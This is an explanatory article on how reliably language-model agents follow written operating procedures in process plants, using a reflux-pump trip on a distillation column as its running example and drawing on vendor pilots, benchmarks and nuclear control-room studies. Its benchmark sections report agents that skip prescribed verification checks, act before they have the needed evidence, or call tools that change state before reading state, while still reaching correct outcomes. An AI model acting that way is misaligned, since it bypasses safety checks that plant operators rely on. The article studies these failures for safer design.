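# How reliable are AI agents that run industrial plants from written procedures?

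## How a process plant is controlled and what its written procedures do

A process plant turns raw material into product by heating, mixing, reacting and separating it as it flows through pipes and vessels. Refineries, chemical works, gas plants and power stations are process plants, and many run continuously for months or years between planned stops. Automatic controllers make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments. A small crew in a control room monitors them and follows written procedures to start the plant, stop it and handle problems in between. A procedure, which software engineers would call a runbook, is a sequence of conditions, actions and checks.

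Researchers and control-system vendors are now trying to give AI agents part of the crew's work. An AI agent is software in which a model repeatedly reads plant information, chooses actions and issues them through tools, without a person choosing each step. The model is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, because it can read a procedure as ordinary text. In closed-loop tests, the agent's actions change the process and the new readings go back to the agent. Researchers have run almost all of these tests on simulators and small laboratory rigs. There is much less evidence from working plants, and most of it comes from vendors.

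### A distillation column and its layers of control

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. It is a tall vessel containing a stack of perforated trays. A steam-heated exchanger at the bottom, the reboiler, boils the liquid, and the vapour rises through the trays. A condenser at the top cools the vapour back into liquid, which collects in a tank called the reflux drum. A pump sends part of this liquid away as product and returns the rest, the reflux, to the top tray. As the reflux runs down through the rising vapour, heavier components condense into it and lighter ones boil out of it on each tray. Without reflux, the top of the column heats up and heavy material contaminates the product.

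The column cannot work for long without that pump, so designers usually install two. Pump A runs while pump B, the standby, sits next to it on a parallel line.

Regulatory control is the lowest layer of automation on this equipment. Its automatic feedback loops hold flows, levels, temperatures and pressures at target values called setpoints. One loop on the column measures the reflux flow at least about once a second, compares it with the setpoint and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference, or error. The adjustment is usually the sum of up to three terms: one proportional to the present error, one proportional to the error accumulated over time, and one that depends on how fast the error is changing. The accumulated term removes small lasting errors but causes trouble when a pump stops, as described below.

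Advanced control adjusts the setpoints of these loops. The most common form is model predictive control, in which a program uses a mathematical model of the unit to plan a series of setpoint changes that keeps every variable within its limits. The program makes the first change, waits a minute or so, takes new measurements and calculates again. On the column, it might adjust steam and reflux together so that the product just meets its purity specification with the least steam.

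Both layers are designed on the assumption that the equipment works. When a measurement crosses a limit set by an engineer, the control system raises an alarm, and a well-designed alarm requires a specific action from the operator. One failure can raise many alarms. In a serious disturbance, they may come faster than anyone can handle, which engineers call an alarm flood.

The operator is the next layer. The operator can use the console to change a setpoint, put a loop in manual and move its valve directly, start or stop a pump, or shut the unit down. A field operator outside opens hand valves and looks at the machinery. Their hardest work is handling abnormal situations, which are departures from normal operation that regulatory control cannot correct and that have not yet caused a trip. A trip is an automatic protective shutdown of one piece of equipment or the whole plant.

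If the crew does not bring the plant back to normal before a limit is reached, the safety instrumented system puts it in a safe state. This system is separate equipment, ideally with its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the control system does not also disable the protection. On the column, it would shut off the reboiler steam if the pressure got very high, whatever the operator or the control system was doing.

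### What the procedures tell people to do

Start-up and shutdown procedures are long, and their order matters. An operator can damage the reboiler by putting steam on it before there is liquid in the bottom of the column. Crews at plants that run for years between stops rarely practise these steps, so the procedure has to include much of what they would otherwise know from habit. Alarm-response procedures are much shorter, often one page per alarm, and list the likely causes, the consequence of doing nothing and the action to take. Emergency procedures cover events such as a fire or the loss of electricity or cooling water. In these events, operators give up production to try to bring the plant to a safe state.

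Procedures also differ in how the operator finds the right one. Some are named after an event, such as "failure of reflux pump A", so the operator has to know what has happened before choosing one. These are quick and specific when the diagnosis is right, but a wrong diagnosis leads the crew through the wrong steps. Others start from a symptom, such as "high column pressure", and give actions that lower the pressure whatever the cause. These still work when the cause is unknown or when two things have failed together, but they are less specific. Cutting the steam, for example, lowers the pressure in most cases, but it also reduces production, which is unnecessary if switching pumps would have fixed the problem. The nuclear industry moved its emergency procedures towards symptoms after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the crew had misread the state of the reactor.

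### The running example: pump A trips

Suppose an electrical fault stops pump A. The reflux flow falls to zero, and the flow loop opens its valve to compensate. This can't restore the flow without a pump, but the loop's accumulated error keeps growing until the valve is fully open. Vapour continues to condense, and the drum fills. Designers often size a reflux drum to hold about five minutes' flow when half full, so the crew has roughly five minutes before it is full. Liquid then backs up into the condenser and covers its cooling surface, so less vapour condenses and the pressure rises.

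On many columns pump B starts by itself. In this example an operator has to start it, and a procedure for the job might run as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

1. Confirm that pump A has stopped: the motor status shows "stopped" and the reflux flow reads near zero.
2. Check the drum level. If it is below 20 per cent, do not start pump B; go to step 6.
3. Put the reflux flow controller in manual and return the valve to its usual opening.
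4. Have the field operator confirm that the suction valve of pump B is open. Start pump B and open its discharge valve slowly.
5. Check that the reflux flow recovers within two minutes. If it does, return the controller to automatic and send the product to the off-specification tank until the top temperature is normal.
6. If there is still no reflux, cut the reboiler steam and then stop the feed.
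7. If the pressure keeps rising, shut the column down.

Step 3 is there because the valve is wide open. An operator who skips it sends a surge of cold liquid into the top of the column and may overload pump B's motor, so that pump B trips too. Step 2 protects pump B from running dry. The reason for each step is not written down, and most written procedures omit such reasons.

The procedure also depends on pump A being the actual problem. A failed flow meter can read zero while the pump runs normally, so step 1 requires two pieces of evidence. A blockage in a suction line shared by both pumps would starve pump B too, and a crew that kept restarting pumps would lose minutes needed to cut the steam.

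### Three technologies sold as autonomous operation

Vendors use "autonomous operation" to describe technologies that have little in common. The oldest is fixed procedural automation, in which engineers program a procedure in advance. A small program might start pump B if pump A stops and the drum level is above its minimum. Larger programs take a whole unit through start-up, wait for each condition before the next step, and stop and call the operator when a condition fails. The same readings always produce the same action, and engineers can test the branches beforehand. But these programs cope badly with anything their designers did not foresee. Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London argue in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* that predefined rules are too rigid for rare faults.

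Reinforcement learning produces a different kind of controller, which does not use written procedures. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results such as pure product or low steam use. Over many trials it learns a rule that converts measurements into valve positions or setpoints. Such controllers have been deployed in real plants, including the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Vyas and Mercangöz accept that the method does well on specialised tasks such as controlling crystallisation, but they point to long training times, the need for a well-defined reward and doubts about its use in anomalous conditions. For example, a controller whose training included no pump trips may not handle one well.

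A language-model agent receives the text of the procedure together with the alarms and current readings, and it produces the next action, which other software can pass to the control system. Its appeal is that it can respond to situations nobody programmed for. For example, if pump B has been dismantled and only the shift log records this, an agent that has the log can take it into account. However, a language model's output varies from run to run and may be wrong in ways that a fixed program's is not. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that such models may invent component names, propose infeasible actions or ignore the limits of valves and motors, and conclude that they are unsuitable as direct controllers.

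Their own design therefore leaves the regulatory loops under conventional control. The language model works a level higher, proposing operating modes and setpoints. A validator, separate from the part of the agent that makes the proposals, accepts or rejects each one before it reaches the plant. The agent stays subordinate to the interlocks, the safety instrumented system and the operators' procedures. Vyas and colleagues consider their agent unsuitable when existing rules already cover the fault, when the process needs a reaction within milliseconds, or when there are so few possible faults that deterministic logic is enough. By that test, an automatic start should handle a plain trip of pump A with a healthy pump B beside it, and an agent is worth considering only when something else is wrong as well.

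An earlier bench experiment shows why speed matters in this choice of layer. Vyas and Mercangöz had language models control a small heater for 40 minutes, with instructions to switch it off above 27°C and on below 25°C. GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, chose the correct action on the first attempt in 99.6 per cent of 554 decisions, but the temperature was outside the band for 1,174 seconds, about half of the run. GPT-4 was slower, making only 128 decisions, roughly one every 19 seconds, and the temperature was outside the band for more than half of its run. GPT-4o mini chose correctly on the first attempt only 72 per cent of the time, yet spent less time outside the band than either of the other models. The researchers attribute GPT-4's poor result to the delay between decisions, since the old action stayed in force while the model worked out the next one, and the rig had no cooling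 to remove leftover heat. They did not compare the models with an ordinary thermostat, so it is unclear how much of the overshoot was due to the heater itself. Newer models may be faster, but a control loop that corrects itself every second does not need a language model.

### Advice and authority in late 2026

Whether a product advises the operator or acts on the plant matters more than whether its vendor calls it autonomous. The trade publication TechTarget suggests that buyers ask what an agent can do without approval. It says industrial agents mostly coordinate work and recommend actions, and that their use in production is limited.

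Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant is a clear example of an advisory system. It is an add-on to one of Honeywell's distributed control systems, the networks of controllers and operator consoles that run large plants. It uses language models to analyse a site's recorded knowledge and warn operators of upcoming problems. Honeywell (2025) described a pilot at the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which cracks heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. According to the company's preliminary figures, the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. At the commercial launch in March, Honeywell (2026) reported an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilot phase, which also included Chevron.

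These are a vendor's claims, and the vendor doesn't say how many warnings were false or how many events the assistant missed, which an engineer would want to know first. Five events is also a very small sample. And when an operator acts on a warning and no alarm follows, it is hard to be sure that there would have been an alarm otherwise. Ten minutes' notice of a slow drift would be very useful on the column, but a forecast is little help with a pump motor that fails without any earlier sign. In either case, the operator decides what to do and carries it out.

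Other suppliers set about the same limit on their agents. In July, Emerson (2026) launched five agents for power and water plants that analyse conditions and recommend actions, and promised that operators "always retain command". In December, the company added agent features for process simulation and refinery planning, which are office work (Processing Magazine, *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities*, 2026). Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* reported in October that the system Honeywell plans for the Nigerian refinery will help engineers investigate problems and evaluate adjustments.

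The published description of the best-documented result from a working distillation column mentions no language model. The German company Evonik Oxeno built fast approximate models of its process from more than a million simulations and used them to recommend operating conditions for, among other things, a distillation that separates 1-butene. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reported that daily steam use fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. This figure compares steam use before and after the dashboard was introduced, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. Operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything, and the company is still developing a way to send results to the control system automatically.

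Honeywell's newer platform, Experion Cognition, comes closest to having authority to act. Honeywell (2026) introduced it in June as a system that makes "recommendations and automated decisions", and planned to sell it from the third quarter. Its showcase is a petrochemical complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where the producer Borouge completed a proof of concept in live production. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports the company's figures, including up to 20 per cent more efficiency and 20 per cent less downtime, but these are estimates of potential gains, not measurements.

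In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Honeywell manager Colin Hams explained that the platform uses a small language model to convert a plant's written procedures into automated work instructions in advance. The plant's own experts verify each instruction before operators can use it, and the model generates none while the plant is running because, as Hams acknowledged, such models can hallucinate. The language model thus helps to write the automation, but during an upset the platform is closer to fixed procedural automation than to an autonomous agent that reads procedures and chooses what to do.

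Some actions do go straight to the process. Control Global's example is replacing a drifting sensor's value with a calculated one. On the column, this would mean feeding the reflux loop an estimated flow when its meter fails, which is useful but narrow. Graeme Laycock, Honeywell's user experience director, gave a slightly different account in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026). He used much the same example but spoke of changes that the user has approved, and said that the operator can pause the system, review the planned action and refuse it.

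None of these companies has described a working plant in which a language model chooses an action during an upset and sends it to the process without a person's approval, though some are moving toward this. According to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced in October that they are developing agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", although plant staff will keep control of critical decisions.

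## How an agent turns a written procedure into plant actions

Before each decision, an agent's software gives its language model the procedure, the current readings and a record of earlier actions. Designs differ in what the model's reply passes through before it reaches the equipment.

Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, places a digital twin between the model and the equipment. The twin, a simulation kept in step with the plant, gives the model a description of the plant's current state and a list of functions it may call, such as opening a valve. The agents are event-driven, meaning the software calls the model when something changes rather than at fixed intervals. A manager agent plans the work, and operator agents respond to the events.

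If pump A on the distillation column stopped, that would trigger such an agent at once, but a drum level that rises slowly without crossing any threshold might not. Xia reports high rates of correct commands, though the control experiments used modular production lines, not continuous chemical processes. Vyas and Mercangöz note that an earlier version of the design could not validate the model's actions or send them back for correction.

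### One step, and where it can go wrong

Suppose pump A has tripped and an agent has to start pump B. It first needs to find the right procedure. A large site has too many procedures to include in every prompt, so the software usually searches for passages whose wording resembles the alarm. A reflux flow of zero fits a stopped pump, a failed flow meter and a blocked suction line about equally well, so the search may return the wrong procedure. *From Detection to Action* (2026) argues that document search is less suitable when recovery depends on the relations among equipment, faults and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions). For example, a drawing may be the only document that shows that both pumps share a suction line.

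Next, the agent should check the step's entry conditions, such as the drum level and the position of pump B's suction valve. The typical error is to act without checking. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models five times each on 285 tasks governed by written manuals. The weaker models often called tools that make changes before calling any that read information, and no model reached very high compliance with the manuals.

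Models can also get the order of steps wrong. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the steps of 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow and asked models to restore the order. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so for 63 per cent of the procedures, and the best score for those with nine or more steps was 33 per cent. The scoring required an exact match, though some household tasks probably have more than one workable order. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote whole plans itself, an automated judge that allowed for harmless variation accepted 92 per cent of them. A plant procedure also supplies the order, so these scores do not measure how often a model would make mistakes in following one. They suggest that a model may fail to reorder the steps correctly if a search returns them out of sequence.

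The readings are another source of error because they go out of date while the model works. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), models set the power of two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan, to hold their average temperature. On the physical rig, each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The previous command stayed in force during that time, as in the researchers' earlier heater test, so new readings conflicted with the model's predictions and it needed more attempts to produce an acceptable action. On a simulation that paused for the model, decisions averaged 12 seconds.

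If a half-full reflux drum fills in five minutes, its level rises by ten percentage points a minute, or nearly six points in 34 seconds. An agent that read 17 per cent and acted 34 seconds later would cut the steam, because the procedure requires this below 20 per cent, even though the drum would by then hold enough liquid to start pump B.

An agent can send a command to the wrong place. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) found that agents called a wrong tool nearly every time when they were offered many more tools than a task needed. Those agents dated from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a control system has thousands of similarly named points, and the tags for pumps A and B may differ by one letter.

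After issuing a command, the agent has to confirm that the plant responded. If the control system accepts "start pump B", that only shows that the command arrived. The motor may fail to start, or it may run while the pump is full of vapour and moves no liquid. Step 5 therefore requires the reflux flow to recover within two minutes. An agent that records "pump B started" and moves on without checking the flow could miss either fault.

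A model's own forecast of the result cannot replace a measurement. In one of the heater examples, the correct temperature rose by only about half a degree in 30 seconds, but the model's prediction was 3.3 degrees too high. Among other mistakes, models ignored heat losses and treated the whole interval as a single calculation step. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the control performance as similar to a conventional controller's. This fits the results on the physical rig, where GPT-3.5's average error was only about a third larger, but in the simulation its error was three times the conventional controller's.

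### What older procedural automation already does

Conventional software avoids several of these errors. The International Society of Automation's ISA-106 committee has published technical reports on automating procedures in continuous plants. The reports break a procedure into tasks, each of which consists of commanding an action, performing it and verifying the result. Automation can range from a screen that prompts the operator to a program that carries out the steps itself.

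Such a program could handle most of the pump procedure without skipping a check or losing its place. A field operator would still have to confirm the position of a hand-operated suction valve, and engineers would have to update the program whenever the plant changed.

Nuclear control rooms have used computer-based procedures since the 1990s. The simplest systems show the paper text on a screen. More capable ones show live readings beside each step and check whether its condition is met, and the most automated can carry out a series of steps once the operator authorises them. None of these systems needs a language model. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes adding an agent to these control rooms, but only as an adviser whose recommendations pass through safety gates. The paper argues that most agent designs aim to complete tasks rather than contain risk.

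### Free text and finite-state machines

When a model works from free text, it has to keep track of its place in the procedure, and it may propose any action at any time. The alternative is to encode the procedure as a finite-state machine. This is a fixed list of states, together with rules that give the permitted next state for each action or event. Software outside the model records the current state, so the procedure no longer depends on the model's memory. For the pump procedure, the machine might look like this:

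| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A stopped | Drum at 20 per cent or more, controller in manual, valve at its usual opening, suction valve open | Ready to start pump B |
| Pump A stopped | Drum below 20 per cent | Steam cut, then feed stopped |
| Ready to start pump B | Motor status shows "running" | Pump B running |
| Ready to start pump B | Motor does not start | Steam cut, then feed stopped |
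| Pump B running | Reflux flow recovers within two minutes | Reflux restored |
| Pump B running | No recovery within two minutes | Steam cut, then feed stopped |
| Steam cut, then feed stopped | Pressure keeps rising | Column shut down |

If the software tests these conditions itself, the agent cannot start pump B with an empty drum. The agent can still be wrong where a condition needs judgement, and a mistake in the encoding will cause the same error in every run.

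Several research systems use this approach. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), SOP-Agent converts an operating procedure into a graph that limits the available actions at each point, while FlowAgent can reject an invalid move before or after the model makes it. *SOP-Agent* (2025) reports 99.8 per cent accuracy with GPT-4 on customer-service procedures, and much lower scores for a general-purpose agent that received the same procedures as bullet points. Its developers made the test themselves and warn that their way of building it introduces bias, so the size of the gap means little.

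*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) makes a more careful comparison. It gave agents the same record of progress as a checklist in the prompt, as instructions at each turn, or as a gate that refuses any action the current state does not allow. With the checklist and the instructions, results depended on how capable the model was. With the gate, results were about the same across models because they depended on whether the encoded state was right. But in a test where the software had to judge from free text whether a task was due, enforcing that judgement made results worse. For the column, this suggests enforcing "drum level above 20 per cent" but giving the agent "top temperature is normal" only as information, unless engineers define a range for it.

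In an experiment closer to a plant, changing the notation without enforcing it brought no such benefit. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, simulated a mixing module in which three tanks empty in turn into a fourth through a partly clogged pipe. The agent had to follow the control sequence and raise the pump power to overcome the clog. They described the module to the agent in prose, in simulation code, or with a state machine and piping drawings. GPT-4o took all 15 expected actions with prose, 14 with the state machine and drawings, and 12 with the code. GPT-4o mini took 13, 13 and 12, respectively.

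The prose and state-machine versions differed by only one or two actions in single runs, which is too little to show which works better. The state machine was only additional text for the model to read. The surrounding program rejected bad actions only until the retries ran out, then sent the last proposal to the simulated plant.

### Planning a recovery through a state machine

Vyas and Mercangöz also used state machines to test planning. They generated 20 random machines at each of ten sizes, from 4 states with 4 permitted moves to 25 states with 300. One state represented faulty operation and another normal operation. A model received the complete list of moves and proposed a path from one to the other. A simulation agent then followed the path and recorded any move the machine did not permit. A validation agent identified the failure, and a reprompting agent revised the instructions and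 sent the problem back, up to five times.

Averaged over the ten sizes, GPT-4o's first path was valid in 93 per cent of cases and GPT-4o mini's in 84 per cent. Both found a valid path for every machine within the five retries, usually in under four seconds. Llama 3.2, a small open model, produced a valid first path in 53 per cent of cases and reached only 61 per cent with retries. At the two largest sizes, retries raised its rate from 25 to 30 per cent.

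The perfect final scores are encouraging, but the task was easier than running a plant. The shortest valid paths averaged only 1.5 to 3.5 moves, because the large machines had so many permitted moves that the goal was never far away. No state changed while the model was planning, and no permitted move ever failed. Ordinary search software would have found the shortest path every time. The experiment still shows that precise feedback can correct a capable model's invalid plan when a reliable list of permitted moves exists, but producing that list is a large part of the work in a plant.

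### Why long procedures are hard

A start-up can easily run to 40 steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67, so about one start-up in three would contain at least one error. To complete all 40 steps without error 99 times in 100, the agent would need to be 99.975 per cent reliable on each step.

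Correcting errors before they do harm makes success much more likely. If checks correct a fraction c of the errors in time, the probability of success becomes (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ. When checks correct nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from 1 in 100 steps to 1 in 1,000, and the probability of success over 40 steps rises to about 96 per cent.

Both results assume that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful. An agent that trusts a failed flow meter will probably be wrong at several steps of the same run. Suppose that one run in ten begins with such a mistake and the agent then errs on a tenth of its steps, while all other runs are perfect. Average accuracy is still 99 per cent per step, but about 90 per cent of 40-step runs are free of errors, compared with 67 per cent if errors were independent. The bad runs contain four errors each on average. The simple formula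 can therefore overestimate how often runs go wrong and underestimate how badly they do.

An early error can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), which tests models on state machines over many turns, separately scores whether each move follows correctly from the previous turn and whether the model is still in the state that a perfect run would have reached. An agent that wrongly treats pump B as running may then score well on the first measure but fail the second for the rest of the procedure. Per-step accuracy may also fall during a long task. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* cites several studies in which compliance declined as instructions accumulated.

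The assumption that checks catch nine errors in ten has the same weakness. A second call to the same model, with the same outdated drum level in the prompt, will often repeat the mistake. Llama's retries give a rough idea of the problem. At the two largest sizes, it was right on the first attempt 25 per cent of the time. Five more independent attempts with the same chance of success would have raised that to about 82 per cent, but it reached only 30. Some machines were presumably harder than others, which would explain part of the shortfall. However, Vyas and Mercangöz found that reprompted models mostly returned to paths they had already tried, despite instructions to avoid them.

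### What procedure-following benchmarks measure

No large public benchmark measures how well agents follow procedures on a running plant, so the best figures come from office and service work. Nandi and colleagues built SOP-Bench from more than 1,800 tasks in ten areas, including patient registration, aircraft inspection and dangerous goods classification. A language model drafted the procedures and human experts checked them. The researchers added redundant text and, in some cases, tools that looked useful but weren't needed. An agent that called tools directly completed 27 per cent of the tasks, and one that wrote out its reasoning between calls completed 48 per cent.

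*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined more closely whether agents make required checks. Its 663 tasks came from services such as banks, libraries and online markets, where an agent has to verify certain conditions before it acts. An agent passed only if it respected every condition, left the database in the correct state and made the necessary checks in the right order. GPT-4o passed 69 per cent of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 per cent. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, passed 92 per cent of the healthcare tasks, the only ones the researchers gave it.

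Scores have risen since. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) cites a later SOP-Bench result of 72 per cent for Claude 4 Opus, although the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored only 63. Schabert and Peters also ran 15,475 trials of their own on 13 of the benchmark's areas. They gave four models either the whole procedure at once or one step at a time, releasing each step only after the model reported the previous one complete. They had first rewritten the procedures to state exact thresholds and name the tool for each step. In a preliminary study with one model, this rewriting raised accuracy from 61 to 83 per cent, more than any change in how they delivered the steps.

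Schabert and Peters found that giving models one step at a time, rather than the whole procedure, raised the share of runs that followed the procedure from 76–95 per cent, depending on the model, to 95–99 per cent. But they counted a run as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When they required a run to call every expected tool, two of the stronger models did slightly worse with single steps than with the whole procedure.

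The effect on accuracy was also mixed. The smallest model's share of answers that were correct and backed by the procedure rose from 61.0 to 67.5 per cent, while the strongest model showed no gain. Accuracy fell in some areas with many branches. In video classification, where the models needed to look ahead, it fell by an average of 22 points. The server released steps in a set order, whereas a true state machine would choose the next step based on the results. This matters for emergency procedures, which branch repeatedly depending on how the plant responds.

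The same trials showed that a correct final answer is weak evidence that an agent followed the procedure. When the prompt contained the whole procedure for vetting business customers, between 31 and 49 per cent of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped the prescribed verification. *BABA-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated work on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 46.7 per cent of 1,974 runs, but did so without breaking a procedural rule in only 33.8 per cent of the 1,974. Among the runs that reached every outcome, the share that broke a rule rose from 11 per cent on easy cases to 45 per cent on hard ones. In many of the violations, the agent acted before it had the necessary evidence.

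Some violations matter much less than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score, and found at least one violation in 48 of them. Across the wider set of runs, the most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which often changes nothing. On a plant, skipping the drum-level check may also change nothing on most days, because the drum usually holds enough liquid. A test that recorded only whether the reflux came back would pass an agent that skips this check, until the drum was too low and pump B ran dry.

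Like plant work, these benchmarks involve written steps, conditions that the agent must check before acting, and tools that are easy to confuse. However, they lack a physical process. SOP-Bench's tools return stored answers, so a reading cannot go stale, a valve cannot stick and no drum fills while the model generates its next step. A plant may be easier in one respect, because software can test many of its conditions numerically, whereas an office procedure may require the agent to judge whether a customer's complaint has been resolved.

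## Where written procedures run out: evidence from human crews

An agent that carries out every step correctly can still do harm if the procedure does not fit the plant. Human crews have the same problem, and some of the most detailed evidence about how they deal with it comes from nuclear power stations, where crews follow emergency procedures closely and practise them on full-scale simulators.

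### Six kinds of gap

The pump procedure for the distillation column could fail to fit the plant in at least six ways:

| Gap | Example on the column |
|---|---|
| The event is not covered | A condenser tube leaks cooling water into the reflux drum, and no procedure mentions this. |
| Two faults interact | Pump A trips just as the condenser loses its cooling water. The drum no longer refills, so pump B soon empties it. |
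| The entry condition misleads | High pressure leads the crew to the procedure for lost cooling water, but the real cause is a drum that overfilled when pump A stopped. |
| An instrument is wrong | The drum level reads 40 per cent when the drum is empty, so pump B runs dry. |
| The equipment has changed | Maintenance staff have connected pump B to another column, but step 4 still assumes that it is available. |
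| Two procedures conflict | The pump procedure requires the crew to stop the feed, while the procedure for the unit upstream requires them to keep it flowing. |

Once engineers know about these gaps, they can close some of them by rewriting the procedures. Interacting faults are harder to cover because there are so many combinations. A unit with 50 possible single faults has 1,225 possible pairs, and the right response to a pair may depend on which fault came first.

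### Three Mile Island and symptom-based procedures

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Steam generators remove heat from the reactor's cooling water, which circulates in a separate high-pressure loop. Pressure in the loop rose, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened on the pressuriser, a partly filled tank that controls the loop's pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

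A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only the command to the valve, not its position. For the first eight minutes, other valves that were closed added to the confusion by keeping the backup water supply from reaching the steam generators. Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor loop. The operators expected a leak to make the pressuriser level fall, but they saw it rising. They had also been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency flow. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak, and about half the reactor core melted.

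Most emergency procedures at the time were organised by event, so they did not help a crew that had not recognised a loss of coolant. After the accident, US regulators required reactor owners to develop symptom-based procedures. At many American plants, the crew starts with the same procedure after every reactor trip, and its checks direct them to a more specific procedure if the readings match one. Meanwhile, a technical adviser, a post created after the accident, uses colour-coded charts to monitor a few critical safety functions, such as core cooling and heat removal. If a chart shows red, restoring that function takes priority over other work, and the crew follows a procedure for doing so, whatever caused the loss.

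These procedures deal well with the mistake made at Three Mile Island. The crew can keep the core cool even with the wrong diagnosis, and is allowed to stop the emergency pumps only when several readings meet written limits. But the procedures still rely on instruments, and the crew has to reach the right page at the right time.

### A test of the new procedures

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) examined how much thinking such procedures leave to the crew. The researchers designed two difficult emergencies and ran a version of each on the training simulators of two nuclear plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, most with four or five members. Some crews worked regular shifts and others were made up of licensed administrative staff. The researchers filmed the sessions and analysed 38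 runs, looking for anything a crew did that the current step of the procedure did not require, such as checking a gauge to test an idea.

The researchers chose emergencies that would expose gaps in the procedures, so the results show how crews behave when a procedure doesn't cover the situation, but not how often that happens. They could also count only what crew members said or visibly did.

### The hidden leak

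In one emergency, reactor water leaked into a low-pressure system that cools the reactor after shutdown. A relief valve sent some of this water to a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The resulting radiation alarms made the event look like an ordinary leak inside containment, so the checks led crews to the procedure for such a leak.

At the first plant, a pipe in the low-pressure system then broke in another building. The procedure the crews were following required them to find and isolate the leak but did not explain how. Another procedure had step-by-step instructions, but no written step led to it, and only four of the 11 crews consulted it. All 11 got out the piping drawings. Eight arrived at a single explanation for the symptoms inside and outside containment, two believed they had two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea of the problem.

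Much of the difference between crews came from whether they noticed an early alarm. It warned of high pressure in the low-pressure system, but it came among many others and six crews missed it. The five that noticed it then checked the system's gauges, although no step required this, and four of them identified the problem early. Four of the six that missed the alarm found the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the other building, phoned with a strong clue. Another crew worked backwards from the burst tank, asked what could have filled it and found the missed alarm on a printout, while the sixth never located the problem.

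Ten crews considered closing a valve to isolate the suspect part of the system. Six decided to close it straight away. The other four waited, three of them because no step they had reached called for it.

At the second plant, a written step did lead to the procedure for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews in the analysis could not reach it by following the text. The step led there only if there was radiation in the auxiliary building. For six crews, the radiation appeared only after they had passed that step, and they had no reason under the rules to go back. The other two took a route that did not include the step. Three of the eight opened the leak procedure anyway.

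All nine crews eventually found the problem in the low-pressure system. Five had realised early that this was not an ordinary leak, because the reactor loop was losing water quickly while pressure and humidity in containment had risen less than they expected.

One crew got stuck in a loop between two procedures. When pressure rose, the leak procedure directed them to a second procedure, which required them to stop all but one of the pumps adding water. The pressure then fell, so they had to return to the leak procedure and restart the pumps. Because the pumps only just kept up with the leak, this could have continued indefinitely. The technical adviser suggested not restarting the pumps, so that the pressure would be falling at the next test and the crew could move on to cooling the plant down. An expert in the procedures later preferred to restart the pumps and ignore the link to the second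 procedure, which also meant departing from the text.

Another crew found that a check for a broken steam generator tube was written backwards. It sent them to the procedure for a broken tube if radiation was not high. The supervisor noticed the mistake, got approval from the shift supervisor and continued along the correct path.

### The leaking valve

The other emergency began with a total loss of water to the steam generators. Crews opened the pressuriser relief valve and closed it again as the procedure required. The valve kept leaking, although the panel showed it as closed, and the procedure did not cover this second fault. At first, the pressure and level fell, as the crews expected because they were cooling the plant. Later the level rose while the pressure kept falling, which the cooling could not explain.

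Across the two plants, 15 crews had to deal with this leak, and ten identified it. The other five missed it, even though they had symptom-based procedures and the fault was much like the one that began the Three Mile Island accident 15 years earlier. Three more crews never faced the leak because they had closed a backup valve along with the relief valve.

Two crews at the first plant show what the successful ones did differently. One looked for a single cause that would explain both the rising level and the falling pressure, suspected the relief valve, and closed the backup valve before the pressuriser filled. The other saw the same symptoms but treated them separately, and at one point suggested a leaking pump seal. It never traced the leak to the relief valve, and the tank collecting the water burst.

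### The dispute over adherence

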